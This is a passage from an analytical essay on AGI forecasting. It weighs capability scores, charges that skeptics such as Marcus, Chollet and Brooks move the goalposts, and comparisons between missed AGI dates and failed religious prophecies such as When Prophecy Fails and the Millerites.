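| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
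| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Total scores may not keep rising at the same pace, because the gains so far have been uneven across abilities. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, and at that pace a system would reach 100 in early 2029. But 17 of the 30 points came from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, where only three points remain. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, 23 were in storing memories, retrieving them and speed, where it had not improved on GPT-4 at all. GPT-5 is more than a year old, though, and newer systems may well do better.

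Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally because they wanted to reward breadth. This is open to the objection that nothing in psychology shows hearing to be exactly as important as reasoning. Doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning would raise GPT-5's score to 66%, compared with 32% for GPT-4. Doubling the weight of the three kinds of memory instead would lower GPT-5's score to 50%, compared with 25% for GPT-4. The choice of weights changes the size of the gap, but GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in both cases.

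A more serious objection is that the scores shouldn't be added at all, because strength in one ability doesn't make up for the lack of another. A person who could not form new memories would struggle in most jobs, however good her mathematics. *A Definition of AGI* concedes that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. The DeepMind proposal avoids the problem by requiring median performance in every faculty. Under a rule like that, GPT-5 is not 57% of the way to AGI, because it fails outright on storing memories.

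Despite these flaws, the score is useful for checking forecasts because its component scores are public. A forecaster can predict next year's score for each ability, and a reader who dislikes the weights can apply her own. If someone later announces AGI because the total has risen, anyone can check whether the memory score is still zero.

### Comparing forecasts of different milestones

AI 2027 takes another approach and mostly no longer forecasts AGI as a single event. It argues that its milestones, the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher, are more definite than the vague term "AGI". This is a good defence, because whether a company would rather lose its software engineers or its AI is a much clearer question than whether a system is generally intelligent.

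The Automated Coder would matter a great deal, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it existed and might argue about it for a year. No company is likely to run the experiment that would settle the question, so the answer depends on what managers would choose in a situation they never face, and most of the relevant evidence is private. Anyone could check the Metaculus conditions by running the tests, but passing them may not matter much.

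When a forecaster changes milestones, readers also can't compare the old and new dates unless they know which milestone is harder. If the new milestone is easier but has a later date, the forecast has certainly lengthened, because the harder milestone can't come first. Lifland's forecast lengthened in this way during 2025, when he switched from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder. If the new milestone is harder but has an earlier date, the forecast has certainly shortened. But if the new milestone is easier and has an earlier date, readers can't tell whether the forecast has lengthened, shortened or stayed the same.

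A forecaster who changes milestones should forecast both the old and the new one on the same day at least once. Statistical offices do something similar when they change how they measure prices, publishing the old and new series side by side for a while. The AI Futures Project partly did this in December 2025, when it ran its old and new models for the same superhuman coder milestone. A forecaster should also keep the original definition online with its date, publish the full probability distribution for each milestone, name who will judge the outcome and on what evidence, and say what will replace a test that people stop running. When the first predicted date arrives, she should grade the old forecast by the old definition, even if she now thinks that definition was a bad one.

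OpenAI still has more than a year to define its goal of an automated researcher by writing down which projects the system must complete, how much human help it may have and who outside the company will check the results. If OpenAI waits until March 2028, it will already know what its best system can do and could define the goal to fit.

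## Do skeptics move the goalposts when capabilities arrive?

Some skeptics move the goalposts, but those who wrote down their predictions have done so less than their critics claim. The charge is hard to test against skeptics as a group, because if one skeptic proposes a test and another rejects it after a machine passes, neither has moved the goalposts. A fair test compares what one person said before a machine did something with what the same person said afterwards.

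### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is the habit of dropping a test of intelligence once a machine passes it. Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of the field. People usually credit the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and as temperamental as a person. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He lowered his opinion of chess instead of raising his opinion of the machine, which is the AI effect. But he admitted that he had been wrong, and his new view fit the evidence,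 because Deep Blue could only play chess.

The Turing test fell out of use with less public discussion. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in 2018 that the press and researchers would stop treating it as a valid measure of progress, but not before 2022. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reprints his note from the start of 2023, in which he observed that coverage of ChatGPT did not mention the test even though chatbots had gone "way past the old comparisons". Brooks had wanted people to drop the test for years, so he did not move the goalposts. The charge applies more to anyone who relied on the test until 2022 and then stopped mentioning it.

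### Marcus and the mathematicians

Progress in mathematics has embarrassed skeptics more than progress in any other field. Todd says former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted AI's recent progress in the subject. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The proof is meant to show that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in a finite time.

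Many others shared Marcus's doubts. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. If Schmidt's forecast amounted to a probability of 50% and "pure fantasy" to 1%, a valid proof would favour Schmidt's forecast by 50 to 1.

But the strongest mathematical claims of 2026 still lack independent verification. OpenAI published its Navier-Stokes proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, so a logical error is unlikely. However, Lean can't check whether the statement proved is the question the Clay Institute asked. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". The institute had not yet given its verdict in September,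 according to TechCentral.ie's *Stokes, spoilers and the rise of ‘vibe mathing’* (2026), and in late October Todd thought formal validation could take several years. OpenAI has since claimed hundreds more results and warned that those without a machine-checked proof could contain errors.

Marcus has given some ground. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a belief that mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, a problem posed by Paul Erdős. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus (2026) called the result "clearly impressive" and told readers to check the fine print. Marcus can praise one result without withdrawing the earlier verdict on Schmidt.

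Marcus's position on AGI has barely changed. In 2022 he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) describes an October 2025 keynote in which he argued that the gains from making AI systems larger had already begun to fade. Repeatedly saying that AI is just reaching its limits is like repeatedly forecasting AGI the same number of years away, and each year of fast progress should have made him less confident. He could answer, correctly, that AI companies now also rely on methods other than increasing size, but he would then need to say how much progress those methods can deliver.

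Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complains that Musk "quietly" pushes his dates back. In the same post, he judges that AI has solved "approximately zero" of the ten challenges behind his bet with Miles Brundage. He has kept that list since 2024, so he has not moved the goalposts on that bet. By the standard he applies to Musk, he should also mark "pure fantasy" as a miss if the proof stands.

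Some mathematicians' reactions to the proof look like the AI effect in progress. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford says AI still isn't making the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the 166-page paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands, though he believes the result could help the field after serious rewriting.

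The complaint about understanding is much older than this proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and many mathematicians objected that the proof explained nothing. Mathematicians who make this complaint today are applying a standard that the field already had. It is harder to tell whether Abouzaid's point about creativity is a new standard, because that depends on what he asked of AI before September.

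Others discount the result because OpenAI's system followed a strategy that two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed. This is relevant to how original the system was. But Grigori Perelman, the only person to have solved a Millennium problem before, turned down the prize money because he thought Richard Hamilton had contributed just as much, and nobody concluded from this that Perelman lacked creativity.

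### Three versions of a puzzle

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has replaced his own test twice. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills and introduces a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet said the puzzles could measure a human-like form of general "fluid" intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems. He also listed the set's weaknesses and said he expected to refine it.

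| Version | Task | Best score early on | Best-known later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | find the rule behind coloured grids | about 20% in 2020 | 76% in December 2024, 98% in early 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | harder puzzles of the same kind | under 5% | 77% in February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | work out how unfamiliar games are played | 0.5% | 63% in September 2026 |

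The last figure is GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC Prize's standard setup for comparing models. The model scored 99.9% with memory-management features that OpenAI designed.

When OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first version of ARC-AGI, Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough. He also wrote that passing the test did not amount to AGI, and that we would know AGI had arrived when nobody could invent tasks easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He said this on the day of the result, which critics could cite as evidence that he was moving the goalposts. ARC Prize had also promoted the benchmark earlier that year as a unique measure of progress towards AGI, which led some people to expect that solving it would mean more than it did.

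The case for Chollet is stronger, though. He had described the first version as a work in progress from the start, and he had found a specific fault in it, since a brute-force search through simple programs could solve about half of its tasks. He conceded that o3 had done something new. Each replacement also exposed his view to a new test that AI systems could pass, which Lakatos would have called a progressive revision.

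His stopping rule is less satisfactory because it depends on people failing to think of a hard enough puzzle, and a skeptic can always say that nobody has tried hard enough. How long each version lasts is a better guide. AI systems reached 76% on the first version about five years after its publication, a similar score on the second after eleven months, and 63% on the third after a little over five months. A new version shows that AI still has gaps, and how quickly scores on it rise shows how long such gaps now last.

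A low score just after a benchmark's release is weak evidence, because it partly reflects how well the designers picked tasks that current AI systems fail.

### A forecast for New Year's Day 2030

The forum post predicting that there will be no AGI on January 1, 2030, opens its case with AI systems' low scores on ARC-AGI-2. It was written in the spring of 2025, a few weeks after the benchmark came out, when nearly every system scored below 5%. Its author called the benchmark a low bar and added in the discussion that even a score of 100% would not show that a system was AGI.

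That is a defensible view of the benchmark, but it doesn't make high scores irrelevant. Take an invented skeptic who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030 and thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will pass some test this year. If she says that a failure would lower her forecast to 6%, conservation of expected evidence commits her to 22% after a pass:

0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 6% = 10%

If a pass would not move her forecast from 10%, the failures were not evidence for it either, and she should stop citing them. The post's author partly accepted this, writing that a high score within a few years would show an incremental step towards AGI, and the high score came within a year.

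The post gives about a dozen other reasons, and readers can check many of them long before 2030. One is that most experts put AGI closer to 50 or 100 years away than to 5 or 10. AI Impacts' latest survey undermines that reason with its date for high-level machine intelligence, but supports it with its much later date for the full automation of labour. Another is that AI has had little effect on the economy, and Todd agrees that large effects on economic output and employment have not appeared. The forecast itself still has about three years to run, and it has held up better than the benchmark evidence its author put first.

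The author also complains that a theory of very rapid future progress is compatible with almost any level of ability today, and that people could have defended it before ChatGPT or any modern AI existed. This is a fair objection to anyone who holds the theory but never says what AI should be able to do next year.

### Brooks keeps score

Brooks has the most complete record of any skeptic here. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that some things would happen by a certain year, that others would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and that a few would not happen in his lifetime, which he takes to mean before 2050. He has never altered the original wording, and he marks each expired date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

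Brooks makes predictions that can fail, and some have. He expected companies to deploy a conversational agent with long-term context by 2025, and in January 2026 he wrote, "I was too optimistic." A more generous grader might have counted chatbots that save notes about earlier conversations. By not counting them, Brooks marked his own prediction wrong but supported his general view that AI is harder than people think. He also expected weekly suborbital tourist flights by 2026, and the two companies that offered such flights have paused them.

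The hardest case is Brooks's 2018 prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he was using a Waymo service in San Francisco that he said "looks and feels like this, 8 years earlier than I predicted." He created a category called "hemming and hawing" rather than marking himself wrong. It covers achievements that look like what was predicted but aren't what companies had promised. Remote staff can help Waymo's cars when needed, and he says that in 2018 everyone understood "driverless" to exclude that.

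He has evidence that the human help matters. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that staff fell behind and stationary cars blocked junctions. But he did move the goalpost slightly, though he fully disclosed the change. His original prediction doesn't mention remote staff, and he added the new category only once he needed it.

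In the summer of 2026, Brooks made one of his predictions easier to falsify. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) he says he will now count services with remote operators. He expects Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and can't see it reaching fifty in 2027, so he has already marked the prediction as correct. He therefore relaxed the rule for a prediction he expected to get right anyway, while his one-city prediction for 2032 would have failed by about eight years under the same rule.

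A scorecard of mostly "no earlier than" predictions also favors pessimists. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in 2025, so he counts the prediction as sound, though he admits the date was probably "wildly optimistic". A forecaster who answered "no earlier than 2100" to every question would have an even better record but would give readers less information.

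He looks much better when compared with the people he was arguing against. He has kept a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars, mostly made by industry executives in 2017. The dates for eighteen have passed, and by his count none of the twenty has come true. He has also recorded how the industry's definitions drifted. A "flying car" used to mean a vehicle that could drive on roads and fly, but now it usually means an electric helicopter with no wheels.

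We can infer little from this about AGI in 2027, because Brooks's list is mostly about machines in the physical world. If an AI system took over all AI research without ever controlling a robot, that would not falsify most of his predictions. His predictions closest to AGI are that an AI system with an ongoing existence "at the level of a mouse" will arrive no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog no earlier than 2048, but he gives no test for either.

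### Human-level already?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment by four academics published in Nature that February, argues that it does and that skeptics are denying something that has already happened. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some AI systems are now generally intelligent. Starting from Alan Turing's 1950 paper, they argue that today's systems would have satisfied him, since the best ones do many of the intelligent things people do and aren't limited to one kind of problem. In their view, skeptics who disagree are confused about what general intelligence requires or are holding machines to a standard biased towards humans.

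*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, argues that the work it replies to slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. The difference matters for forecasts because forecasters who give dates for AGI nearly always mean something closer to the ability to do most jobs. A ten-year-old can't do most jobs, though she has general intelligence in the sense that she can turn her mind to almost anything.

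Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, cited the Nature comment as an example of relying too much on benchmark scores. They also accused Chen and colleagues of joining others who had redefined AGI away from its original emphasis on generality. So each side says the other has moved the goalposts, and neither can settle the dispute by appealing to an original definition, because AGI never had one agreed meaning.

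Four months before the Nature comment, though, Marcus had put his name to the AGI definition under which GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, with zero for long-term memory storage. His rejection of the claim that AGI had arrived was consistent with that definition, and his critics can hold him to it if a later system scores close to 100 across all ten abilities.

### When a new test is justified

The best argument for changing a test comes from Patel (2025), who expects AGI within a decade or two. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he admits that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work, but it couldn't. AI companies had overcome what he and others once thought were the last obstacles, including general understanding and reasoning, yet nobody had AGI, which he defines as AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work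 jobs. He argues that it is rational to conclude that those jobs involve more than he had realized.

Patel argues that because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, companies would spend trillions on AI that could replace them, and they weren't doing so. Believers often answer that businesses take years to adopt any technology, but Patel calls this "cope". He borrows a reply from the researcher Steven Byrnes: skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once, so an AI system with the same abilities should too. Patel thinks the missing ability is continual learning, which means picking up skills on the job as people do.

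This is a better defence than Hofstadter had for chess, because it relies on an outside result. Patel decided that the old tests were too easy because he had expected passing them to have a large economic effect, and it did not.

The economic evidence since Patel wrote fits less well with his claim that AI was becoming more useful only at the rate that people with long timelines predict. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027 forecast that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Patel had imagined revenues in the hundreds of billions by 2030, and at this rate companies will reach them much sooner. But $100 billion is still only a three-hundredth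 of, say, $30 trillion in wages, and AI has not automated most knowledge work.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what AI can do. OpenAI used an unreleased model for its Navier–Stokes proof, and a model that nobody can buy earns nothing directly. Fierce competition could make very capable AI cheap, and a government could forbid companies to use it. In each case, a skeptic who looked only at revenue would conclude that the ability was missing. Revenue could also overstate what AI can do, since companies might spend trillions on AI that helps their staff without replacing anyone.

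Patel predicts that he will change his test again. He expects AI companies to have made significant progress on continual learning by 2030, and he expects to say then that AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z". He is unusually candid about this, but he can later define X, Y, and Z as whatever AI still lacks. If he does that every few years, no advance in AI will ever count against his view that something essential is missing. Similarly, no missed date will count against the view of a believer in short timelines who always answers that "adoption takes time".

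Patel's position is testable because, although his list of obstacles may change, he will have to concede if AI fully automates 95% of knowledge-work jobs. His defence would become as unfalsifiable as the forecasts it opposes if he raised that figure after AI reached it, or if he took low revenue as proof that AI lacks some ability but dismissed high revenue as a bubble. It would also fail if passing a test never raised his probability of AGI, because he would then be dismissing every test once AI passed it while still citing the ones AI fails.

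The 95% test can't refute him until AI has already replaced nearly all knowledge workers, and anyone who had to prepare for that would want to know sooner. His claims about the obstacles can be tested earlier. In December 2025 he named continual learning as one obstacle and thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years. If AI systems learn on the job as well as people do by 2028, he will have been wrong about that, whatever he then decides X, Y and Z are.

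## Do missed AGI dates resemble failed prophecies?

Some missed AGI dates resemble failed prophecies, at least in form, because the people who predicted them keep their belief after the year passes and choose a new one. Critics who draw this comparison usually rely on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study of a flying-saucer group by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 2025 a researcher who had read Festinger's private papers argued that the book's main claims were false.

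### The flood of December 21, 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials guided her hand to write messages. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers.

They wanted to test an idea that Festinger soon expanded into the theory of cognitive dissonance. Conflict between a belief and an observed fact is uncomfortable, and people try to get rid of the discomfort. Dropping the belief would work, but it may cost too much. The psychologists expected a failed prediction to make someone more fervent under five conditions:

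1. She holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects what she does.
2. She has acted on it in ways that are hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, and she recognises this.
5. She has the support of other believers.

According to the book, the saucers missed several deadlines, and early on December 21 Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. The book says the believers had been turning most reporters away but now telephoned the newspapers themselves. The psychologists concluded that the believers were seeking converts because a belief feels truer when more people share it.

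### What Festinger's papers contained

Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, disputes nearly all of this and finds that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. Martin was already receiving messages telling her to spread the news in the spring of 1954. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of her chief followers, sent an announcement of the flood to editors and publishers. The book says that apparently none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine Roundhouse. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

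The psychologists also described similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. The psychologists treated this as part of a period of little recruiting. On December 18, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier predicted time, she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they presented this as a sign of how hard the group was now working to win converts.

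The researchers' conduct is harder to excuse. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with doubt and asked for help, and Laughead gave a long speech about all he had given up and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer faked psychic messages. When a psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, the same observer pressed her to stop her inquiry.

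The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She attracted new followers, who compiled her later teachings in 24 volumes. Kelly reports that none of the volumes defends the prophecy or the message that replaced it.

Others think Kelly goes too far. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief in *Alarm Bells Went Off* that the focus on recruiting was narrow and that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after 1954. Kelly answers that only belief in Martin's own prophecy should count. But Laughead told the same UFO magazine, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted." Kelly calls this backtracking. Laughead's remark also saves the prophecy by replacing a physical rescue with a spiritual one, which nobody could have seen.

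Psychologists have defended the theory, if not the study. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, a response to a New Yorker article about the controversy, points out that Festinger never said belief would always intensify or that the effect would last, and that many other studies support the theory in quite different situations. This is a fair defence of cognitive dissonance, but it gives little support to the popular lesson that believers become more committed when a predicted date passes. By The Debrief's count, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group. If the group collapsed despite so much encouragement from them, its faith was probably weaker than the book suggested.

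The dispute also shows how easily people find dissonance in their opponents. Harmon-Jones, a psychologist who defends the theory, accuses the New Yorker's writer of avoiding inconvenient evidence, as the theory predicts people will. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* discuss whether Festinger vindicated his own theory by holding on to a claim that his evidence contradicted. Both claims of dissonance may be right, but neither establishes what happened in Martin's house.

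### What groups do when the date passes

In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), the scholar of religion J. Gordon Melton found no later study that confirmed the rise in recruiting. He drew on the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt, who had described three ways a group can continue after a prophecy fails. It can admit an error in the date, blame some person or force for interfering, or claim that the prophecy came true after all. Melton thought the last was the most common. He called it "spiritualization" because believers usually decide that the event happened on an invisible plane.

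The Millerites are the best-known example. William Miller, an American Baptist preacher, took the 2,300 days in a biblical passage to mean 2,300 years and calculated that Christ would return around 1843. When Christ did not return, the movement adopted later dates, ending with October 22, 1844. Melton puts its membership at about 50,000. After the 1844 date passed, Miller confessed his error, but most of his followers did not give up. Some set new dates, including one in 1854, and after each failure fewer people would accept another.

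Hiram Edson had waited for Christ with other believers in Port Gibson, New York. The next day he came up with the explanation that lasted. He decided that the date had been right, but that Christ had entered the inner room of a temple in heaven that day instead of coming to Earth. This kept Miller's calculation but attached it to an event that no observer could check. The people who agreed with Edson became the Seventh-day Adventists.

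Sometimes believers reread the prophecy instead. Melton describes a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group in which about 135 members spent 42 days in fallout shelters, waiting for a nuclear war. When they came out, they re-examined their leader's recorded prophecies and found that she had never predicted an imminent attack. They decided that God had been testing them. Other groups keep setting dates. The sociologist Robert Balch and his colleagues followed a Baha'i sect whose leader, Leland Jensen, set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995.

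Each of these responses has a possible counterpart in AI forecasting:

| Response | Religious example | Counterpart in AI forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the event has happened | Edson's heavenly temple | announcing AGI without defining it |
| Set a new date | Jensen's twenty dates | replacing 2027 with 2030 |
| Blame human error or interference | the shelter group's misreading | blaming careless readers or a slowdown in development |
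| Disband | Martin's group | no longer publishing forecasts |

A forecaster could have good reasons for any of the responses in the last column, since readers do misread forecasts and companies do slow down. But it matters a great deal whether the forecaster mentioned the excuse beforehand. AI 2027 stated in August 2026, well before the dates it had named, that its forecasts assumed no deliberate slowdown, whereas the people in the shelters discovered their misreading only after six weeks underground.

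Researchers disagree about how often groups survive a failed prophecy. Melton thought that failed prophecies tend to strengthen groups. Dawson (1999) reviewed many cases and also concluded that many groups survive, though only some recruit afterwards. Kelly objects that groups that survive are much easier to find and study than groups that fall apart. According to Kelly, of the five groups Melton offered as survivors, two disintegrated immediately, one lost many of its members, and the fate of another can't be verified. Kelly also found that Dawson had counted a Canadian group as a survivor although Dawson's own source described it as defunct.

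Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Dawson lists the Millerites as surviving only "for a time", while Melton counts several million Adventists as present-day Millerites. Similarly, when an AI forecaster gives up "AGI by 2027" but still expects AGI soon, a critic can describe this as either a concession or a refusal to learn.

### Religious and conspiracy readings of AGI

The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the most detailed comparison between AI and prophecy in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He studied popular science books by technologists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil and found the main elements of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, including dissatisfaction with the present world, the coming of a perfect one, and new bodies for its inhabitants. In the modern version, people copy their minds into machines. Geraci also argued that these promises bring researchers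 prestige and funding. He was describing where the ideas came from and how they benefit their promoters, which doesn't show whether the machines will work.

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025) writes that AGI is "a lot like a conspiracy theory" because the idea is flexible enough to survive disappointments, promises a better future to those who see a hidden truth, and offers salvation from the world's troubles. He calls a machine that is smarter than people and can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". He also quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who points out that computers and the internet existed when people named an age after them, but AGI does not exist.

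Heaven's first feature is again the charge of unfalsifiability, which fits some forecasters much better than others. The word "conspiracy" fits less well, because conspiracy theorists normally believe that a group is hiding what it does, and AI companies announce in press releases that they are trying to build AGI. Vallor's observation is a good reason not to speak of an "AGI age" yet, but it doesn't count against a forecast, since forecasts are about technologies that don't exist yet.

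Other writers make a narrower claim about how people talk about AGI. Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion quoted in HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025), sees "forms of magical thinking" in the popular imagination around AGI. In March 2025, a columnist wrote in The Irish Times' *AI is already a focus of endless delusion, magical thinking* that he suspected superhuman AI would not arrive within a couple of years, but that people would start talking as though it had. A year later Jensen Huang said that AGI had been achieved, so the second half of that guess has already come true.

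### Testing the comparison

A prophet can't easily attach a probability such as 35% to a prophecy. Melton explains that for Christians a failed prophecy puts God's integrity at issue, because it means that God did not speak. In 1961 an Englishman named Richard Grave reported that a Christlike figure had promised a revelation "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967 and had called this plan "absolute". By contrast, the AI 2027 authors gave AGI between a 35% and a 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

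Grave's prophecy failed outright at Christmas 1967, and his followers then reinterpreted it. A 35% forecast can't fail outright, so it doesn't meet Festinger's third condition, and it's unclear from his theory how such a forecaster will react to a miss. The theory applies better to people who say "AGI 2027" without qualification.

Publishing their reasoning distinguishes AI forecasters from failed prophets less than their defenders might expect. Miller published his reasoning too, and anyone with a Bible could follow the arithmetic. But his starting figures came from scripture, so new observations could do little to change them, whereas later measurements corrected Ajeya Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Inputs that AI forecasters choose by judgement, such as the time horizon an Automated Coder will need, are easier to correct with new observations than Miller's figures but harder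 than Cotra's estimate.

Prophets, like AI forecasters, sometimes make intermediate predictions. Josiah Litch, a follower of Miller, predicted that the Ottoman Empire would fall in August 1840. When the sultan accepted help from European powers that month, Litch announced that the prophecy had come true, although the empire lasted until 1922. An intermediate prediction is therefore useful only if the forecaster has written down in advance what would count as success. People other than the forecasters measure METR's time horizons and the revenues in the AI 2027 scenario, and some of the scenario's predictions have clearly missed. Huang's announcement looks more like Litch's claim that his prophecy had come true.

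In 2026 the AI 2027 authors brought their forecast forward, which none of the groups that Melton describes did with their dates. Those groups also changed their dates only after the predicted day had passed, while Kokotajlo gave up 2027 as his median almost two years before that year began. This pattern of revision is the clearest difference between the AI 2027 authors and the prophets, but it doesn't extend to everyone who forecasts AGI, since Elon Musk's dates have only moved later.

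**Social and financial commitment.** The comparison is strongest here. Many people who expect AGI soon have chosen careers because of it (Festinger's second condition), and they work and socialise with others who agree (his fifth). Company leaders also have a financial motive, since predicting AGI may attract investors, whereas Laughead lost his job for spreading Martin's message. The Irish Times columnist thinks these leaders sincerely believe in AGI and also profit from the hype. The humanities scholar James O'Sullivan, quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, finds it suspicious that the loudest "prophets" of superintelligence are building it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that people who warn of extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

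Financial motives don't explain every forecast. They are unlikely to explain Kokotajlo's, because when he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose his shares. But Festinger thought that a large sacrifice makes a belief hard to give up. The best evidence against that worry is that Kokotajlo lengthened his timeline in 2025. Skeptics have commitments too, since a critic who has publicly doubted AI for years would find it embarrassing to concede.

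Dario Amodei's promise of an end to cancer and Alzheimer's would fit easily into the books Geraci studied, and so would the warning that AI may kill everyone. The comparison with prophecy is weaker for forecasts about whether AI can do a software engineer's job. Those forecasts predict neither salvation nor doom, even if the people making them often expect one or the other to follow.

### Truth and trust

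Defenders of short timelines reply that none of these resemblances bears on whether AGI is near. A forecast doesn't become false because it sounds religious or because some of its believers are afraid. The Pentecostals in the shelters had a supernatural reason to expect nuclear war and were wrong about when it would come, but nuclear war was a real danger. The study of their group appeared in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and dismissing the danger because a sect believed in it would have been a serious mistake.

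The record of failed doomsday prophecies is also weaker evidence than it seems. Every prophecy of human extinction that has come due has failed, but if one had come true, nobody would be alive to count it. This problem affects only predictions of extinction. People would probably survive the arrival of AGI long enough to notice it, just as Miller's followers expected to notice the return of Christ.

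The critics can reasonably reply that the resemblance can affect how far to trust the forecasters even if it isn't evidence about AI. Suppose an onlooker gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, then hears a group of forecasters announce that it is close. If they would say so 90% of the time when AGI was close and 10% of the time when it wasn't, their announcement should raise her estimate to 69%. But if their careers, friendships and finances would lead them to say so 60% rather than 10% of the time when it wasn't close, her estimate should rise only to 27%.

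The forecasters' resemblance to a sect doesn't help her choose which of these figures to use. Their record is a better guide, including whether they have ever announced that AGI was further away than they had thought. She can also check some of the evidence without trusting them, because METR publishes its time horizons, but she can't check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

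## What have bets and pre-registered forecasts settled?

Bets and scored forecasts have shown that AI's abilities and revenue grew faster than most forecasters expected. They have settled much less about when AGI will arrive, even for people who lost money on the bets.

### Seven conditions

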